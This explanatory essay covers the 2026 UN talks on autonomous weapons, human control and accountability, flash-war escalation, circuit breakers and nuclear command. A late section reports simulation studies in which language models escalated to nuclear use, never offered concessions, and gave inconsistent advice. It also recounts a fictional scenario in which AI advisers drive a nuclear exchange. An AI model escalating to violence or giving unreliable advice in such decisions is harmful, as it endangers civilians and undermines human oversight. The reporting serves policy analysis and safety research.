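The commander would have to weigh how the risk to civilians grows with the area and duration of the search. As a rough example, suppose ten civilian vehicles cross the area in half an hour and the software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for launchers. The chance that it mistakes at least one is about 18%. If the area were twice as long and twice as wide, with similar traffic, 40 vehicles would cross it and the chance would rise to 55%. If the drones instead searched the original area for five hours, the chance would be 87%.

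Limits on area and time reduce the risk only to the extent that the estimated error rate is accurate. Fog or an unfamiliar type of lorry might raise the actual rate from 2% to 30%, and the software would then misidentify three vehicles in half an hour on average. If the army launched only two exploding drones, they could still hit no more than two vehicles. A limit on the number of attacks therefore gives protection that limits on area and time do not, much as a limit on total orders would have protected Knight Capital when each order looked normal. It is also easy to enforce with exploding drones, because the army can launch fewer of them. Some delegates evidently thought this limit redundant, but the Red Cross rightly argued that it was not. Unfortunately, the chair's proposals left it out.

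### "Meaningful" and "context-appropriate" control

Campaigners have wanted a treaty to require *meaningful human control* since about 2013, when Article 36, a British organisation, brought the phrase into the debate. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person must understand the weapon and the situation, make a real decision about a particular attack, and be able to answer for it. "Meaningful" sets a minimum level of control, and any less is unacceptable however pressing the circumstances.

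The December draft instead requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The amount and timing of control can vary with the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that when delegates discussed the phrase, the chair asked whether a person must always oversee the moment of selection and attack, or could exercise control indirectly beforehand. The phrase allows indirect control beforehand. It sets no minimum level of control, which makes it similar to the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09.

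Some governments would not accept even that. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that at the March 2026 session, the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, noted that the group had agreed on the importance of human judgment and control but was struggling to put them into words.

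In the last week, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" describes only the judgment. Another United Nations transcript records the debate. Israel's delegate supported the change because the original wording could suggest that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Britain's delegate argued that people are only one source of control over a weapon. Portugal had objected that morning that control must be inherently human. Greece accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The new wording appears to have remained in the adopted text.

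The British argument makes sense as engineering, because a geofence controls a drone without a person watching. But the new phrase could let an army cite limits that a manufacturer programmed years earlier, even if nobody has considered whether they suit the current attack. A clearer rule would require a person to set the limits for each attack and let the machine enforce them.

Ireland proposed a stronger rule requiring that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond, too few for a person to intervene usefully. Ireland's wording would probably also have barred the mission with two drones, because jamming would prevent anyone from calling them back.

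The Red Cross supports meaningful human control, but its position was closer to Singapore's than that phrase might suggest. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. An army could meet this standard with a small search area, a short time limit and good knowledge of what is in the area. The disagreement is then mainly about whether such limits are compulsory. The Red Cross considers them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Canada's delegate said they were not existing or cumulative obligations and should depend on context.

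### What the Red Cross wants to add

In August the International Committee of the Red Cross called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty but asked for two more provisions, both in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. It would also cover systems whose *target profile* represents a person. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, such as the heat and shape of a tank. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) had suggested writing rules around these patterns because weapons that otherwise look very different all use them.

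The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces. Human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort.

The second provision would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Under humanitarian law, an ordinary object can also become a lawful target because of its location, purpose or use. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal service. A drone programmed to attack that bus might arrive after the bus has returned to civilian use, whereas a tank would still be a military objective.

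In the invented mission, the two provisions would allow attacks on missile launchers but not on soldiers or lorries. The restriction to objects that are military by nature would also have barred the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whereas a ban on targeting people might not have.

Russia generally replies to proposals like these that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions. There are better objections. Enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets, and a base attacked by infantry at night might need a gun that fires faster than its guards can. An army may also have good reason to attack a bridge or a lorry full of ammunition, neither of which is military by nature. It could still attack them with a weapon whose target a person has chosen, so the restriction would hamper it most where jamming makes that impossible.

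Neither provision would prevent a weapon from misidentifying its target, as Patriot did with the Tornado, and people would still die in attacks on tanks and ships. But the restriction to objects that are military by nature looks like the more valuable of the two, because it rules out the targets whose status is hardest to determine from camera images.

### Who wants a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its parties. By November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The November count used a looser test, so comparing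 the two figures doesn't show how many governments changed their minds.

Austria's delegate told the September meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle anything. Panama's delegate proposed capping the group's meetings at five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself. Switzerland wanted a treaty but could accept a package with both binding and voluntary parts.

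The United States prefers voluntary rules. Its delegate praised the experts' definition and their work on human judgment, then asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. The delegate's proposals included smaller groups for technical and legal questions and voluntary exchanges about how each country follows the law. Such exchanges could be useful, since countries publish little about how they review these weapons, but they would also postpone a decision on a treaty.

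Russia goes further and would leave the "forms and methods" of human control to each state. Its delegate argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia wants the group to remain a forum for discussion.

Türkiye joined the consensus in September but attached so many conditions that the text would hardly affect it. Its delegate said that the word "must" only reflects duties a state already has, that control need not be constant and direct, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty. Türkiye also ruled out sharing source code or training data, much as American trading firms did when they opposed Regulation AT.

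France and Germany were among 42 states that declared the draft ready for negotiation in September 2025. Britain did not join them, which Article 36 criticised in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later, France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would accept less if others objected. Britain called for a mandate with broad support and did not ask for a treaty. Because the forum needs consensus, asking for broad support comes close to accepting whatever the most reluctant governments will allow.

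### Is existing law enough?

Nobody in these talks argues that autonomous weapons are outside the law. Whatever the weapon, an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. Russia concludes that new rules are unnecessary. Most governments reply that the existing rules were written without machines that choose targets in mind.

The old rules don't make clear what counts as one attack in the drone mission. A commander must judge whether the civilian harm expected from "an attack" is excessive. If the whole half-hour search is one attack, a single judgment before launch may be enough. But if each strike counts separately, someone must judge each one, which nobody can do after launch. Lawyers disagree about which reading is right, and the mission's legality could depend on the answer.

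A voluntary text could settle questions like this if enough armies followed it, which is a point in favour of the American approach. But a government could drop a voluntary rule as soon as it became inconvenient. A treaty would give military lawyers, courts and parliaments a firmer rule to rely on. At the March session, Pakistan's delegate argued that the group should judge a safeguard by whether it deals with modern weapons rather than by whether its wording already appears in the law.

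Negotiators made the heaviest cuts to the parts of the draft that went beyond existing law. They kept the bans on attacking civilians but removed or weakened the limits on target types, changes to the mission and modified software. If governments adopted the September text unchanged as a treaty, it would mostly bind armies to do what the law already requires.

A better treaty would still have little effect on a government that breaks the law deliberately. It would probably mainly affect armies that want to comply and need to know what to build and buy.

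### Who is responsible when nobody chose the target?

Suppose one of the two drones hits a bus full of civilians. The developers had tested the software and reported its error rate, the lawyers had approved the weapon, and the commander had chosen a quiet area. A war crime generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness, so if everyone acted reasonably, probably none of them committed one. The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, but if the army took every feasible precaution, there may have been no violation.

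The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons are unethical because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He reasoned that the programmers could not predict the machine's choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine would be pointless. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly argues to governments that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

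The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied in 2013 that someone still decides to use the weapon. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded town, knowing it can't tell soldiers from civilians, is as guilty as one who shells the town. The December draft likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The United States also accepts this principle.

Schmitt is right about reckless commanders, but his argument doesn't cover honest mistakes. These also go unpunished when people choose the targets. Nobody was disciplined for the Patriot shootdown of Lieutenant White, even though a person had given the order. Autonomy makes the problem worse because it spreads the decision among more people and removes the person whose account would help explain what happened.

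Saving each drone's settings before launch would make up for part of that loss, because investigators could better tell an honest mistake from a careless one. The July draft required *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its decision, but the adopted text omits the word. The chair also shortened the paragraph on internal investigations to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs, and France later listed the practical side of accountability among the gaps. The text will be hard to enforce because it requires human responsibility but not the evidence needed to establish it.

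### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties told the expert group to "elaborate an international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International.

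The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said this would delay a ban on weapons that target people. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now write an instrument, not just its elements. The experts could use the time to restore the limits on mission changes and modified software, which France and the United States have both said need more work in some form. But the parties must still adopt the result by consensus, so the governments that blocked a treaty mandate this year can also block a treaty in 2028.

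Supporters of the rules could negotiate a separate treaty outside this convention. Governments that lost patience with it did so to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and neither treaty needed Russian or American consent. South Korea, India and South Africa warned in September against splitting the talks like this. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and since 2025 five European countries that border Russia have left the one on mines. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set stricter limits than Russia would accept in Geneva, but it would probably not bind several of the armies developing these weapons fastest.

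## Could armed drones have circuit breakers

The UN draft limits what an army's weapons may attack, but it does not address how opposing armies' weapons might react to each other. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, warns that opposing machines could behave like the trading programs of May 2010. They might start or widen a war before people could step in, a scenario Scharre and others call a *flash war*. Some writers want to prevent flash wars with a military version of the market's circuit breaker.

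### How a flash war could start

The argument has five premises:

1. Rival armed forces will operate autonomous weapons close to each other, even in peacetime.
2. Faster responses win fights, so each side will let machines respond without waiting for a person.
3. Neither side can test its machines against the other's real software, so nobody knows how the two will interact.
4. Some interactions will turn a small error into a growing exchange of fire before anyone can stop it.
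5. Leaders who have lost ships or people will find it hard to back down.

A fault could start a war, or greatly expand one, without either government choosing it. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that competition may force armies to speed up even when they would rather not. He expects large-scale fighting at machine speed to be several decades away.

Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* gives a harmless example of such a loop. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs drove a biology textbook above $23.6 million on Amazon. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of repricing raised the price by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book to $23.6 million in about 52 rounds. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral.

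Suppose two fleets are programmed to return fire automatically. Fleet A fires two missiles for each one fired at it, and fleet B fires one. A software fault makes A fire four missiles. B fires four back, A fires eight, B fires eight, and so on. If each response takes ten seconds, each fleet has fired 124 missiles within a minute and a half.

In general, if A fires *a* missiles for each one it faces and B fires *b*, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is more than 1 and dies out when it is less. If A had fired only one missile for every two it faced, each fleet would have stopped after seven.

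Real fleets would run out of missiles, and a subsonic missile takes about six minutes to travel 100 kilometres. Officers would have some time to think if their machines waited for an impact before responding, but almost none if the machines responded to a launch. Cyberattacks are more like automated trading, because they travel almost instantly and use no ammunition. Defense One describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' network defences automatically hack back at any attacker, so each counterattack triggers the next.

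Requiring a person to approve every attack might not break the loop. In a fictional scenario in *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), American and Chinese leaders rely on AI advisers. A fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel and sinks it at 4:35 a.m. The Chinese system puts supply and cyber units on alert, and the American system interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends a show of force. The Chinese system then predicts an American strike and recommends striking first. By 6:24, a nuclear exchange has killed millions, although people authorised every attack. The story is not evidence of how likely such an escalation is, but it identifies a real gap in rules that require only human approval.

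### Why enemies cannot copy an exchange

Markets have several advantages that armies lack.

| A stock exchange | Two enemies |
|---|---|
| It sees every order sent to it | Each side hides its forces from the other |
| It can halt all its members at once | Nobody can halt both sides |
| A short halt costs most traders little | The side that stops first may lose ships or ground |
| Prices give an agreed measure of trouble | There is no agreed measure of escalation |
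| It can cancel extreme trades | Nobody can undo a strike |

Some markets have lacked these advantages too. When the New York Stock Exchange's brake took effect in 2010, trading orders went to other exchanges, and in October 2025 nobody could halt all the crypto exchanges together. Two armies are more like the crypto exchanges than like today's American share market.

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, sets out the most detailed plan for battlefield circuit breakers. It proposes an "escalation metric" that would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a breaker. If the metric rose too fast, the breakers would pause or scale back attacks on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

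The plan acknowledges that combat has no central control and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the breaker. It accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats to avoid a wider war. Few governments would agree to that in advance, particularly those that expect to be the defender.

The metric would also depend on information from the combatants, who have good reason to lie. An attacker could understate its forces, or deliberately set off the breaker just after seizing an island. A side that expected a pause might rush to take ground first, much as traders may sell early when they expect a halt.

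Checking compliance would be harder still. The plan cites as a precedent the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That body's inspectors can count shells and test samples, but an army could remove a breaker from its drones with a software update.

### War games with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. This is risky because the same setting is used to send a message and to permit the machine to fire, as with the order to make the Patriot launchers "ready" in 2003.

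RAND calls its study exploratory. A war game can reveal how a crisis might escalate, but its designers decide how the imaginary machines behave, so one game cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that nobody had properly tested the claims about flash wars. In early 2023, CSIS ran games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised an invented country whose ally was under threat from a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly gave some players an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and told the others that its capabilities were unknown. Both groups otherwise faced the same events.

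The two groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly. Most players combined military steps with diplomacy or other measures, and those who knew less about the rival's AI sought more diplomatic contact. This is some evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes leaders more aggressive.

This evidence is weak because each group had only about 15 people. Even if the information had doubled the share of players choosing an aggressive option from 30% to 60%, a standard test on groups that small would probably have missed the difference. People made all the decisions, so the games also could not test whether machines would escalate too fast for people.

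### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. In each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move and acted simultaneously. Their public statements did not have to match their actions, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

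Each model played 14 times, with a game against a copy of itself counting as two. The table shows the share of those 14 plays in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

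The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

Payne's program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the affected model was told. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had already chosen extreme steps. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

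GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. A military pause with a known start time could similarly encourage a last strike before it begins. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and could not fully separate the effects of the two.

The game also encouraged the models to fight on, because every match had a winner and most ended in a knockout. Payne did not have people play the same game for comparison. Each round waited until both models had chosen a move, so the results concern the models' willingness to escalate, not the speed of machines.

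In a simpler and much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

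When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A commander who asked such a model the same question twice might therefore get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The low rate of nuclear use differs from Payne's results partly because a game involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons at each turn would use them in about 26% of games that long. That is still far below the 79% for Payne's Gemini. An opponent who hits back, the need to win and the deadlines probably explain much of the difference. The multiple-choice questions had no opponent, and the two studies also used different versions of Gemini.

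Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The two studies are a good reason not to let a language model control nuclear weapons or act as the only check on another system. They do not estimate the chance of a real flash war.

### Why there has been no flash war so far

Nobody has recorded a flash war. Warships have had defences with automatic modes since the 1980s, but crews have seldom used these modes in combat, and the defences mostly shoot at incoming missiles, not at the ships that launched them. Ukraine and Russia were already at war when they fitted target lock to their drones, so it would be hard to tell if the drones made that war worse. The record suggests that today's weapons do not readily trigger each other. There is little evidence of what would happen between two fleets with orders to return fire automatically, because no such fleets have faced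 each other for long.

Older history gives some reassurance, because few major wars have grown out of accidents between ships or aircraft, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). A partial exception is the second Gulf of Tonkin incident, in 1964. Bad weather and false radar returns convinced Americans that Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking, and the United States then expanded its role in the Vietnam War. But people decided to do so, and some officials had already wanted a larger role.

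In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash. Nobody died, and the two countries did not go to war. CNAS suggests that drones could help stabilize a crisis, because attacking one is a smaller step than attacking a crewed aircraft. Scharre doubts that such incidents would lead to full-scale war unless leaders wanted an excuse. The premise that leaders will find it hard to back down is therefore the least certain part of the argument, at least while only machines are lost. An automatic exchange of fire that sank a crewed ship would be a much harder test of whether leaders could back down.

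### A pause that one side can adopt alone

Scharre's own proposal, "human circuit breakers", needs no referee. Each army would limit how much damage its machines could do before a person had to act to let them continue. In the example of the two fleets, the limit could be ten automatic missiles, after which a commander would have to authorise more.

| Who has the limit | Missiles A fires | Missiles B fires |
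|---|---|---|
| Neither fleet | 124 after 90 seconds, and rising | 124 after 90 seconds, and rising |
| Both fleets | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 10 | 10 |
| Only B | 24 | 10 |

When two machines are responding to each other's attacks, a limit on either one stops the exchange, even if nobody can command both, because each response needs a new attack to trigger it. This is the main weakness in the claim that battlefields cannot have circuit breakers.

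The last row shows the disadvantage to B if only B has a limit, since it faces 24 missiles and fires ten. A deliberate attacker would also keep firing after B stopped, so B's commander would need to tell an accident from an attack and authorise more missiles quickly. If the enemy knew the limit, it could plan around it, but a secret limit would not reassure the enemy.

The limit should apply to missiles fired at the enemy's forces, not to those that intercept incoming weapons. Interception rarely triggers a new response from the other side's machines, and stopping it would leave crews defenceless. A sensible safe state would keep sensors and missile defences running but hold back counterattacks.

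No treaty requires limits of this kind, and the UN's experts dropped their draft limit on the number of attacks. An army could still adopt one on its own to protect itself, since a malfunction could use up its missiles and give the enemy a reason to attack.

### Rules between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea in 1972. It set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. According to CNAS, the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s.

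Scharre suggests a similar "autonomous incidents agreement" in which countries would tell each other how their machines will behave. It would apply to tense encounters in peacetime, and he doesn't expect it to hold in a war. Such an agreement could close a gap in the existing rules. CNAS (2024) points out that the Russian fighter's behaviour in 2023, which included dumping fuel and flying in front of the drone, would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

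CNAS proposes that the United States and China agree to provide radio frequencies for contacting drones, avoid blinding their navigation sensors and keep nuclear weapons off them. Either side could suspend the rules, except those on nuclear weapons. The rules would work best for things the other side can observe, such as a drone's position, lights and radio broadcasts. An outsider cannot readily tell whether a drone is flying itself or what would make it shoot. The two countries could therefore verify a rule that keeps drones a set distance from foreign ships, but they would have to trust each other to follow a limit on automatic missiles.

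One side can adopt circuit-breaker rules for its drones before the other agrees to them. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran an exercise set in a future crisis in the South China Sea. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should follow such rules even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Tom Shugart, who organised the exercise, argues that the United States would lose little, because it would probably program its drones this way anyway. Predictable behaviour by one side removes one source of confusion, though it cannot prevent every collision.

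Hotlines are too slow to interrupt an exchange that lasts 90 seconds. They would be more useful during a pause, when one government could explain that its first shots were a mistake, but only if the other government answered. CNAS reported in March 2024 that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links and seemed to treat them as a reward for good behaviour, though there were signs of progress.

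Wider agreements have lost support from the largest military powers. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on military AI. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is close to a human circuit breaker, but it leaves the details to each country. Neither Russia nor China had joined the declaration by March 2024, when representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington to discuss how to apply it. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined to sign the joint declaration, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

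### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Governments agree more readily about nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the same principle.

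These commitments cover the decision but not necessarily the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing, and he reported a malfunction. A rule requiring a human decision would have helped little if he had trusted the screen, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

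Scharre says it is unclear what the American commitment allows, and wants the armed forces to define acceptable uses of AI in nuclear operations, in secret if necessary. The United States already seeks confirmation of a missile launch from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. Scharre proposes that an AI warning could likewise need confirmation from a different algorithm trained on different data.

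The second algorithm would have to be independent of the first in practice. Two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile in 2003, and Ross and colleagues found that capable language models tend to make related errors when they trade. Agreement between two similar models could make a false warning more convincing, so checking the warning against separate radar data is better than running a second model on the same data.
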